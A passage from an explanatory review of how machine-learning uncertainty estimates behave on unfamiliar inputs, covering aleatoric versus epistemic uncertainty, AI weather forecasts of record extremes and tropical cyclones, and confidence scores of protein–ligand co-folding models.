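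The size of the epistemic part also depended on which parameters the researchers gave distributions. On the same data, it averaged 0.0019 with distributions over the coefficients that determine the curves' shapes, 0.0080 with distributions over the curves' amplitudes instead, and 0.0085 with distributions over both. The amount of training data was identical, so the fourfold difference reflects which alternatives the researchers allowed in the model. The two versions with larger epistemic uncertainty also had larger errors and worse calibration on familiar flows.

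### Why a shared error appears in neither part

An error that all the alternatives share adds nothing to the variance among them, so the epistemic part does not include it, as with the five models in the first section. Inside the training data, the noise output would have learned to include this error, but on unfamiliar inputs the aleatoric part omits it too, because the model learned its noise estimate from errors at other inputs.

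The fusion ensemble is a useful comparison because the physics code it approximates gives the same growth rate each time it runs on the same plasma state. With almost no noise in the target, practically all of the surrogate's error is epistemic, yet the spread of the five networks still understated it in the extreme cases. An error in the physics code would be even harder to notice. It would affect the training and test data equally, so the surrogate could have perfect coverage and still be wrong about a real SPARC plasma. Kumar and colleagues state that their intervals do not account for such errors.

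Haußmann and colleagues count both model bias and a change of domain as sources of epistemic uncertainty, although they point out that more data from the original domain removes neither. By this definition, the turbulence model's epistemic uncertainty on a new shape was large, and the model's estimate captured only a small part of it.

Eidi and colleagues suspect that one cause was their approximation, which treats all coefficients as independent and can make the spread too small. They suggest training on more varied flows and using ensembles or more flexible distributions. An ensemble or a more flexible distribution could recover disagreement that the approximation leaves out, but it would not help with errors that all the plausible curves share, as happened with the carbon networks.

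### Can the two parts be separated?

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the usual definition, which separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by whether it can be reduced. Critics object to this definition and to the usual estimates of the two. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, from ICLR Blogposts, argues that popular definitions of the two contradict each other.

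Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the test data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, or the average noise that the current model estimates, and these can all differ. The turbulence model's noise estimate is the last of these, so its near-constant value on new geometries is no evidence that the real scatter stayed constant. Bickford Smith and colleagues also criticise a widely cited claim that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. They argue that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust the model, and that testing against outside data is essential.

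*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that defining epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind can conflict with its standard measure, which is how much information a hidden fact would give about the outcome. Suppose that all training data come from region A, where every outcome is a fair coin flip. In region B, every outcome equals the same hidden bit, 0 or 1, which has no effect in region A. Someone who knew the bit could predict region B perfectly, so the uncertainty there is entirely epistemic by the standard measure. But no amount of data from region A reduces it, so it is irreducible under that definition, even though a single observation from region B would remove it.

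Young divides epistemic uncertainty into the kind that more data of the same type would reduce and the kind that only data from a different source would reduce. Predictions for new machines and geometries can involve a lot of the second kind.

The same paper shows how an ensemble can miss this uncertainty. In a noisy version of the example, region B's outcomes match the hidden bit 90% of the time. Young trained ensembles of eight networks on many simulated versions of the problem, similar to how TabPFN learns. The bit is 0 in half of them, so the best prediction is 50%, and every network converges to it. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.37 throughout, on a scale where a coin flip is 0.69. As the networks converged, the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.23 early in training to 0.0004 at the end. A calibration test would not detect this, since outcomes predicted at 50% do occur half the time.

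Ensembles can also overstate epistemic uncertainty. Young shows that, for linear models with more weights than data points, the variance between ensemble members at a new input is proportional to the square of the scale of their random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the stated epistemic variance on the same data. Real ensembles lie somewhere between these two cases, and in both the spread depends on the training procedure.

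Experiments on images show that the two estimated parts of a model's uncertainty often overlap. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) used a standard formula to split the uncertainty of twelve methods on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99, so an image with a high value for one usually had a high value for the other. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

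They had more success with two separate estimators. Mahalanobis distance, calculated from a network's internal features, was the best method for detecting slightly corrupted images. It was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, which was the measure of true ambiguity, and its rank correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. But the detector had been trained on the same corruptions at the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. A distance measure tuned on one kind of unfamiliarity may therefore be less useful for another.

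*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also estimates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty from different signals. The epistemic part, the variance of an ensemble, was related to the model's errors. The aleatoric part was nearly the same for correct and incorrect predictions, but it tracked disagreement between annotators when the training data included that disagreement. This is evidence that a model can learn two distinct quantities, but it doesn't show that either would be the right size on unfamiliar inputs.

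### Choosing where to collect data

The strongest practical reason to keep some version of the distinction between noise and disagreement among models is that it helps decide what to measure next. Suppose a laboratory can make one more measurement, either at input A, with a noise variance of 4 and a variance between models of 0.1, or at input B, where both variances are 1. If the uncertainties are normal, measuring at B reduces the variance between models by 0.5, while measuring at A reduces it by only about 0.002, because the noise hides most of the information. A laboratory that looked only at total variance would choose A, where the total is 4.1 compared with 2 at B.

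Bickford Smith and colleagues compared two ways of choosing new training data, one using total uncertainty and the other using a disagreement-based score called BALD. BALD led to better models, even though it was the worse estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited data. The researchers suggest this may be because BALD better estimates how much the next observation will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which is what matters when data arrive a few at a time. They would still replace the aleatoric–epistemic split with a calculation of how much specific new data should reduce the expected loss in a specific decision.

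That calculation requires deciding where the data will come from, which is also Young's main concern. A single epistemic number doesn't show whether the model needs more data or different data. An engineer who responds to high uncertainty about a curved step by simulating more hills could use the whole simulation budget and learn little about the step. Mixing in relevant cases helps only if there are enough of them. If one case in 10,000 comes from the new regime, a random sample of 1,000 will probably include none.

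For the fusion surrogate, Kumar and colleagues recommend adding cases from the slow physics code for highly elongated plasmas close to the wall, particularly those with a magnetic X-point at both top and bottom, instead of adding cases evenly across the operating range. During operation, they propose using a prediction directly if the ensemble's spread is below 1.5 times the validation average, and using it with extra monitoring if the spread is between 1.5 and 2.5 times that average. Above that, the control system would act conservatively or rely on independent monitoring, and the slow code would be run as a check when time allows.

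## Weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes

Meteorologists can check a forecast as soon as the day arrives, whereas few measurements exist for checking a model of a new machine or channel shape. Weather also often goes outside its historical range. On a global land grid, temperatures in 2020 exceeded the local record for the month more than 160,000 times. These cases allow many more tests of extrapolation than a laboratory could provide, but the results depend heavily on how researchers select and score them.

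Physics-based weather models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. The usual benchmarks come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a single detailed forecast called HRES and an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. AI weather models are neural networks that predict the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead and then take their own output as the next input. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model. The equations of motion still hold when weather breaks a historical record, but a network may have had no examples that extreme to learn from.

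### Strong cyclones removed from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such a gap on purpose. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. They trained the FourCastNet model on ERA5 data for 1979–2015, once on all of the data and once without any sample in which the pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. To check that a smaller dataset wasn't the problem, they trained a third version with just as many samples removed at random but the strong cyclones kept.

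The test cases were 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with central pressures below 970 hPa. For each training set, Sun and colleagues trained five networks and ran each from 51 starting states, giving 255 forecasts at a time. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from networks trained with strong cyclones fell below 970 hPa. All 255 forecasts from networks trained without them stayed above 980 hPa for five days. When a forecast started from a cyclone already below the 988 hPa limit, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the pressures in their training data.

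Across all 20 cyclones, no forecast from these networks reached the lowest observed pressure. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. Sun and colleagues point out that the forecasts gave no sign of being wrong. The ensemble members differed in both starting state and network but shared the same error, as the carbon networks did under compression. The networks were as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and on the cyclones' tracks, so routine tests would not have revealed the problem.

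### Errors that grow with the margin of the record

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures in real records. They took the highest ERA5 temperature from 1979 to 2017 as the heat record for each grid cell and calendar month, and defined cold and wind records in the same way. They measured distance by how far a new value passed the old record. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES for 2018 and 2020. All four models give a single value for each place and time, so the study tests predictions rather than stated uncertainty.

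Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), and all three AI models predicted wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time, especially in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and this error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on forecasts near the most extreme training value. They expected AI models that forecast a whole distribution to have similar difficulties because those models learn from the same data.

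### How selection makes an ideal forecast look too low

Part of this pattern would appear even without a cap. Networks trained on squared error learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes, because that minimizes expected squared error. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfect forecast of the average will be too low, on average, among cases that turned out extreme. This shortfall never shrinks as the threshold for "extreme" rises.

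Suppose that, given everything a forecaster could know, tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve centred on 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the old record is 40 °C. The ideal average forecast is 38 °C. Over many such days its errors cancel, but an evaluator who keeps only the record days gets a different result:

| Days kept | Share of days | Average temperature | Average error of the 38 °C forecast |
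|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0 °C | 0 |
| Above 40 °C | 15.9% | 41.1 °C | −3.1 °C |
| Above 41 °C | 6.7% | 41.9 °C | −3.9 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | −4.7 °C |
| Above 43 °C | 0.6% | 43.6 °C | −5.6 °C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly with the margin, even though the forecast is ideal and has no cap. Grading a language model only on questions with unusually large answers can create the same bias.

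The selection effect is weaker in real evaluations because they pool days with different forecasts. If both the forecasts and their errors follow bell curves, the average shortfall for each degree above the month's average equals the unpredictable share of the temperature variance. GraphCast's typical error two days ahead is about 1 °C. If the predictable part of the temperature varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 °C, the unpredictable share is 1/17, or about 6%. Forecasts of a record 12 °C above the month's average would then be only 0.7 °C too low on average. The selection effect should be modest at short lead times in places with variable weather, and grow as the weather becomes harder to predict.

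Selection alone also doesn't explain why HRES did better. A single physical simulation follows one possible course of the weather, so it resembles a random draw from the bell curve more than the curve's average. On the record days in the table, such draws would still average 38 °C, the same 3.1 °C too low, because they don't depend on what later happened. Their scatter would also make the typical error larger. A model that does better on record days must use better information, lean towards extremes or benefit from the choice of reference data.

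The choice of reference data matters a great deal for temperature. Meteorologists have no perfect global record of the weather, so they compare forecasts either with ERA5 or with ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of the atmosphere at the start of each HRES forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For heat records selected with ERA5, these are the typical errors two days ahead:

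| Reference for measuring errors | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 2.27 °C | 1.42 °C |
| Operational analysis | 0.87 °C | 1.40 °C |

Zhang and colleagues followed the common practice of comparing each model with its own reference, so the comparison here is between 0.87 and 1.42. This also avoids much of the selection effect for HRES, because they selected the records from one dataset and measured HRES's errors against another. In the coarser-grid comparison, HRES's error on these records was slightly smaller than its error over all cases, 0.96 °C.

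Zhang and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They also compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using the operational analysis throughout, and HRES still did better on records. It also did better in cases where both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, a selection that avoids choosing cases by outcome. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues selected jointly forecast heat records, the ranking again depended on the reference. For observed wind records, they found that HRES had smaller errors under every combination of references.

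### Keeping false alarms in the score

An evaluation restricted to observed records never penalises a forecast of a record that doesn't happen. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, measured how much this matters. One of them, Zhongwei Zhang, is also the first author of the study that found HRES superior. They compared HRES with operational AI models in 2022, at lead times from 1 to 10 days. For heat records, the counts were:

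| Model | Observed records that it missed | Forecast records that didn't happen | Forecast records per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest heat records, partly because it forecast 50% more of them than occurred. It generally ranked first on squared error when only observed records were counted. The AI models did better at longer lead times on a version of squared error that also counts false alarms, but that version penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, which favours models that rarely forecast records. Biegert and colleagues found that the models carried similar amounts of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and differed mainly in calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and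 Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model in the same way before comparing them and found the AI forecasts more informative in most settings, including for records.

Forecasting a whole distribution avoids having to choose between an average and a single possible outcome. The standard score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

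CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observed value y was at most z and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble, the score equals the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. With one member, it is the absolute error. Lower scores are better, and the score is proper, like the interval score.

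The threshold-weighted CRPS includes only values of z above a chosen threshold, such as the old record. An equivalent method is to raise every member and outcome below the threshold up to the threshold, then calculate the ordinary CRPS. Suppose the record is 40 °C. A cautious ensemble has members at 36, 38, 40 and 42 °C, while an alarmist one has 40, 42, 44 and 46 °C:

| Ensemble | Score on a 42 °C day | Score on a 38 °C day | Average if one day in four reaches 42 °C |
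|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Alarmist | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

The alarmist ensemble scores better on record days alone, but its false alarms make its average score over all days four times as high (lower is better). Because the threshold comes from historical data and every day counts toward the score, a forecaster gains nothing on average from exaggerating the risk of a record.

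### How often AI ensembles forecast heat records

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applied these scores to two AI ensembles over land in 2022, WeatherNext 2 with 64 members and the operational version of GenCast with 56. WeatherNext 2 is trained to minimise the CRPS, while GenCast generates each forecast by gradually removing noise from a random field. The researchers compared both with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at lead times of up to five days, using ERA5 records from 1979–2017 and treating the operational analysis as the truth.

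They also tested tail calibration, which means that forecast probabilities remain correct for extremes. Outcomes should exceed a threshold, such as the existing record, as often as the forecasts imply, and the sizes of the excesses should match the forecast distribution above that threshold. If forecasts give a 10% chance of breaking the record and a 1% chance of breaking it by at least two degrees, then a tenth of new records should beat the old one by at least two degrees. A model can have good coverage overall and fail both conditions.

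The first column of figures tests the first condition at a lead time of three days, and the second gives ranges over all lead times:

| Ensemble | Observed heat records ÷ records implied by the forecasts | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| GenCast | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| Physics-based | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 0.72 | 9–16% |

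Heat records occurred 48% more often than implied by the physics-based ensemble, which was therefore too confident that records would not occur. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast forecast records at nearly the right frequency and also came close to meeting the second condition. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles, particularly GenCast, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

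The last column is harder to interpret because it counts only observed records. In the earlier example, with a mean of 38 °C and a record of 40 °C, the outcome lies above all members of a perfect 50-member ensemble one time in 51, or about 2%. Nearly all of those outcomes are records, and records occur on 15.9% of days, so about 12% of records lie above every member. With a record of 41 °C, the share is about 28%. Shares of 9–17% are therefore compatible with good calibration, and even a perfect ensemble would produce some of the physics-based ensemble's 39–45%.

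The statistically corrected ensemble shows another weakness of this measure. Wessel and colleagues fitted the correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, as weather services routinely do. The correction reduced the share of records above every ensemble member to the AI models' level, but it also made the ensemble forecast too many records. The ratio of observed to forecast records includes all cases, so it is better evidence about coverage. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it didn't. By this score, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected physics-based ensemble by 24% at three days and the correction by 14%.

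Wessel and colleagues grouped all temperature forecasts by ensemble spread, which is the forecast's stated uncertainty, and found that the typical error rose roughly in proportion to the spread for both AI models. GenCast's spread was slightly too small in its most uncertain forecasts. The physics-based ensemble's spread was only 65–70% of its typical error at short lead times and about 88% at five days.

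Like the earlier results, these depend on the reference dataset. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI models' spread was too small, by nearly as much as the physics-based ensemble's. Which model forecast records best depended on the score and the time of day. Both AI models were trained on the operational analysis in a final stage. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 did clearly better than the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 in 2020, but worse against the operational analysis.

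Measurements from 5,778 weather stations provide a more independent check. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at a lead time of three days and by 19% at three and a half days, with slightly smaller gains for GenCast. But 50–52% of station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Part of this shortfall probably arises because a grid-cell forecast averages over an area many kilometres across, while a thermometer measures one point. Without a local correction, the ensembles would still be overconfident when used to estimate the probability of a record in a particular town.

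### Records broken by wider margins

A record that falls by a tenth of a degree is hardly an extrapolation. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore measured depth, the margin of a record divided by the standard deviation of that month's highest values over 43 years. If a place's July maximum typically varies by 1.5 °C from year to year, a depth of 2 means 3 °C above the record. They tested four AI ensembles over land in 2022: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a smaller version of GenCast. Their records covered 1979–2021. The table gives the reduction in threshold-weighted CRPS relative to the physics-based ensemble, measured against ERA5, as a range over the four AI ensembles:

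| Type of record and lead time | Threshold at the old record | Threshold at a depth of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Heat, 10 days | 2–10% | 26–46% |
| Cold, 2 days | 34–41% | 20–42% |

The advantage for heat grew with depth at both lead times, whereas a soft cap would suggest that it should shrink. However, only 28 of about 4.8 million combinations of grid cell and time passed the heat threshold at a depth of 2, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from days without a record. For WeatherNext 2, such days accounted for about 99% of the improvement two days ahead, even when the threshold was the old record. On the 28 deep heat records, its ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

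The physics-based ensemble forecast about eight times as many of these deep heat records as occurred, which helped it on the 28 cases and hurt it on all the others. The AI ensembles weren't tail calibrated at this depth either. The ratio of observed to forecast records was about 1.5 for WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen, which forecast too few, and about 0.4 for U-Cast and GenCast-mini, which forecast more than twice as many as occurred. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that their thresholds come from ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of the physics-based model, so part of the growing advantage may reflect this mismatch.

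When scored against the operational analysis, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble on heat at the old record, but mostly better at greater depths. Cold records are better evidence that an AI ensemble can anticipate the extremes themselves. On the 203 cases at a depth of 2, WeatherNext 2 had an average threshold-weighted score of 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the physics-based ensemble.

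For wind, the gains shrank with depth and lead time. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles scored 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, while GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead and at a depth of 2, only ArchesWeatherGen still scored better. WeatherNext 2 forecast about five times as many of these wind records as occurred, whereas it forecast too few deep heat records.

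### Cyclone tracks and peak winds

To forecast a cyclone, a model must predict extreme winds and also place the storm correctly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated AI ensembles on 178 cyclones, including 53 from 2025. They scored location forecasts by turning the ensemble members' predicted positions into a smooth probability map and measuring the probability density at the observed position. For the 41 cyclones from 2025 with enough usable tracks, WeatherNext 2 (under its research name, FGN) did better than the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of cases, and GenCast did better in 78%.

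Both AI models made peak winds too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble's average stayed within 10% of the operational analysis. The AI ensembles also had calibration errors. The choice of cyclones probably contributes to these errors, because the evaluation included only cyclones that eventually reached hurricane strength and started forecasts early in each one's life. Even a well-calibrated ensemble would include some members in which the cyclone never gets that strong. But the physics-based ensemble was tested on the same selection, so selection can't fully explain the AI models' weak winds.

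Another likely cause is the training data, since ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the winds in both AI models remained close to ERA5's, even after further training on the operational analysis. The models did reproduce the link between low pressure and strong wind, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. An ensemble can therefore have realistic cyclones in the right places and still give too little probability to the most destructive winds.

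A good average score can hide this problem. In the regions around cyclones from 2021 to 2023, GenCast had a better CRPS than FourCastNet 3, another AI ensemble, but it underestimated peak winds more than FourCastNet 3 did at lead times of up to about six days.

### Local records and weather new to the model

The record studies define novelty separately for each place and month. The United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but ERA5 contains many such days in southern Spain. A record March temperature in northern India can also be well below what is normal there in May. A network's global training data may therefore include many examples of the weather behind a local record. An unfamiliar combination of wind, pressure and moisture can also occur without breaking any record.

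Sun and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet can transfer what it has learned between regions. They removed strong cyclones in only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, from the training data, then tested the networks on Category 5 cyclones in that region. The networks predicted intensification in every case, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific cyclones, they were about as accurate as networks trained on the full data. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case, in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because it resembled past extremes in other regions.

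However, models cannot always transfer what they learn from one type of storm to another. The networks that failed had trained on many storms with pressures below 988 hPa, because such pressures are common outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. The networks had not trained on storms that combined very low pressure with the structure of a tropical cyclone. The margin by which an event breaks a record is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has learned the relevant process.

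Some of Wessel and colleagues' records for 2022 may have been within the local range of WeatherNext 2's training data, because the model trained on data through 2021 and they defined records by the years up to 2017. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by extending the baseline to 2021. Their other three AI ensembles had trained only on data through 2018 or 2019. Both ensemble studies cover a single year, though, and a few large heatwaves can account for many of a year's records.

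Wessel and colleagues provide strong evidence that AI ensembles can give well-calibrated probabilities for new local heat records, at least on the grid of the operational analysis, but they say explicitly that their results don't rule out a problem with extrapolation beyond the training distribution. The 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee are evidence of what can happen when a whole class of events is missing from the training data, but FourCastNet doesn't learn to predict a distribution, and its spread came only from varying the starting states and the networks. A more direct test would be to remove the most extreme heatwaves worldwide from the training data of a model such as WeatherNext 2, retrain it, and check how much probability it gives to the removed heatwaves.

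## Protein–ligand structures unlike those in the training set

Structural biologists can also test their models on new cases, because laboratories keep adding experimentally determined structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Some new structures closely resemble older ones and others don't, so researchers can compare how accuracy and confidence change as structures differ more from the training data. In the best-known protein models, confidence comes from a separate output that developers train to estimate the model's error, rather than from the spread of several predictions, as in weather forecasting and the carbon simulations.

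### What co-folding models predict

Many drugs are ligands, small molecules that bind to a pocket in a protein. A ligand's pose is its position and shape in the pocket. A co-folding model takes the protein's amino-acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure and predicts the positions of the atoms in both. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, is the most famous. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a structure remains (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). Different random starts can give different structures, so users commonly generate 25 and keep the one with the highest confidence.

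Each structure has sharp local detail even when the predicted atom positions are uncertain. A wrong pose can therefore look as precise as a correct one, and the uncertainty is visible only in the confidence scores or in differences between the 25 structures.

Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) describe a similar model, Boltz-2, that also predicts affinity (how tightly the ligand binds). They trained the affinity output on laboratory binding data, separately from the structure and confidence outputs.

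### How pLDDT and ipTM are trained

The local distance difference test (LDDT) compares distances between nearby atoms in a predicted structure with those in the experimental structure. AlphaFold 3's estimate of its own LDDT is called pLDDT. To train this estimate, the developers had the network generate a complete structure in fewer, larger steps than usual. They compared the result with the experimental structure and trained a part of the network called the confidence head to predict the errors. The confidence head also estimates the error in the position of each part of the structure relative to every other part.

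The interface predicted TM-score (ipTM) turns these relative errors into a number between 0 and 1. For a ligand, it uses the errors between the ligand and the protein. An error of e contributes

1 / (1 + (e/d₀)²)

where d₀ is a length that grows with the size of the complex and is about 6.4 Å for 300 amino acids. An error of 0.5 Å contributes 0.99, an error of 2 Å contributes 0.91 and an error of 5 Å contributes 0.62. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if it is within 2 Å of the experimental one, so an ipTM of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds. If all the errors were equal, it would correspond to about 2.7 Å.

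*Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (2026) found that scores such as ipTM rank protein complexes well but have large calibration errors if users read them as probabilities, so an ipTM of 0.85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of success.

*Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* found that the ipTM formula would rank the structures for each complex almost ideally if the error estimates it uses were accurate enough. The model learns to predict both these errors and the structures from the same kind of data. On an unfamiliar complex, it therefore has to extrapolate both, and the estimated error may be small where the actual error is large.

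Abramson and colleagues reported that AlphaFold 3's confidence was well calibrated on newly released structures. However, they did not remove structures related to the training data from that test, so it provides little evidence about the model's calibration on unfamiliar complexes.

### Runs N' Poses

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, built the Runs N' Poses benchmark to measure the effect of familiarity. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix, the four models they compared. They counted a pose as correct if its root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) from the experimental pose was below 2 Å and it reproduced the distances between ligand and protein well.

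The similarity score between a new system and a training structure is the product of two numbers. One is how much the two ligands' poses overlap in volume and chemical features. The other is the share of the new pocket's amino acids that line up with the pocket in the training structure. An overlap of 0.8 and a share of 50% give a score of 40 on a scale of 0 to 100. A familiar ligand in a new kind of pocket therefore gets a low score, as does a familiar pocket with a ligand in a new pose. Each system's similarity to the training set is its highest score against any training structure.

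All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 29% of the 90 ligands in the least similar group, those with scores below 20. Such cases are easy to miss in an average because about 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses have a similarity above 50. The share is 87% in PoseBusters, an older benchmark on which these models do very well.

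The unfamiliar systems don't seem to be inherently harder. Škrinjar and colleagues ran a conventional docking program, which uses a physics-based score to fit a ligand into a given protein structure. Given the experimental protein structure and pocket, it did about equally well at all levels of similarity to the training set. The co-folding models usually found the right pocket, so their main difficulty was with new ligand poses in otherwise familiar pockets. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than Boltz-1 but was not discernibly better on unfamiliar systems.

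### How confidence changes as similarity falls

For each model, Škrinjar and colleagues found the ipTM threshold that best separated correct from incorrect poses. It ranged from 0.75 for Chai-1 to 0.99 for Protenix, so the same ipTM means different things in different models. They then took 250 correct and 250 incorrect predictions from each similarity group and checked how many the threshold classified correctly. The share was 70–90% for Boltz-1 and less than 75% for the other models, with no clear trend with similarity for any of them.

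This is good news for ranking, but the equal numbers of correct and incorrect poses hide the falling success rate. Suppose that a threshold accepts 75% of correct poses and 25% of incorrect ones, whatever the similarity:

| Complexes | Correct poses | Poses above the threshold | Correct poses among those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 65% | 92% |
| Unfamiliar | 25% | 38% | 50% |

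Fewer unfamiliar complexes exceed the threshold in this example, so confidence falls as similarity falls. But it falls much less than accuracy. Poses with a high ipTM are right 92% of the time for familiar complexes and only half the time for unfamiliar ones. The real figures will differ, since the threshold may accept different shares of poses in each group. Still, if ipTM sorts poses about equally well everywhere while success becomes rarer, a high score must become less reliable. Converting ipTM into a probability using data from familiar complexes wouldn't help, because a high score would still be converted to 92% for unfamiliar ones.

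Other datasets show that the usefulness of ipTM depends on what is unfamiliar. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Boltz-1 on 253 complexes of G protein-coupled receptors, a large class of drug targets, all from receptor families missing from the training set. The model placed 37% of ligands within 2.5 Å, but ipTM accounted for about half the variance in the error. A common mistake was putting a ligand that binds elsewhere on the receptor into the main pocket. Those predictions consistently had an ipTM below 0.80, so a user could have caught them.

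*PRETZEL* (2026) found a weaker relationship for cyclic peptides, which are short chains of amino acids closed into a ring. ipTM accounted for roughly a quarter of the variance in error, and many predictions with an ipTM above 0.8 were more than 5 Å off. ipTM also had almost no relationship to whether the model had closed the ring. Developers train the confidence head to predict certain kinds of positional error, which don't include missing chemical bonds.

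*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used a third dataset, made up of 489 previously unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, a part of a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 got about 70% of the poses right, and neither accuracy nor confidence depended strongly on how much a ligand resembled those in the training data. However, although the new ligands were chemically different, they bound in a pocket that probably appeared many times in the training data, since up to 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 ligands were public before the models' training cutoffs.

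### Agreement among 25 poses

The differences between a model's generated poses also measure its uncertainty, without needing a confidence head. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches across seven models on Runs N' Poses, using 13,396 sets of 25 poses.

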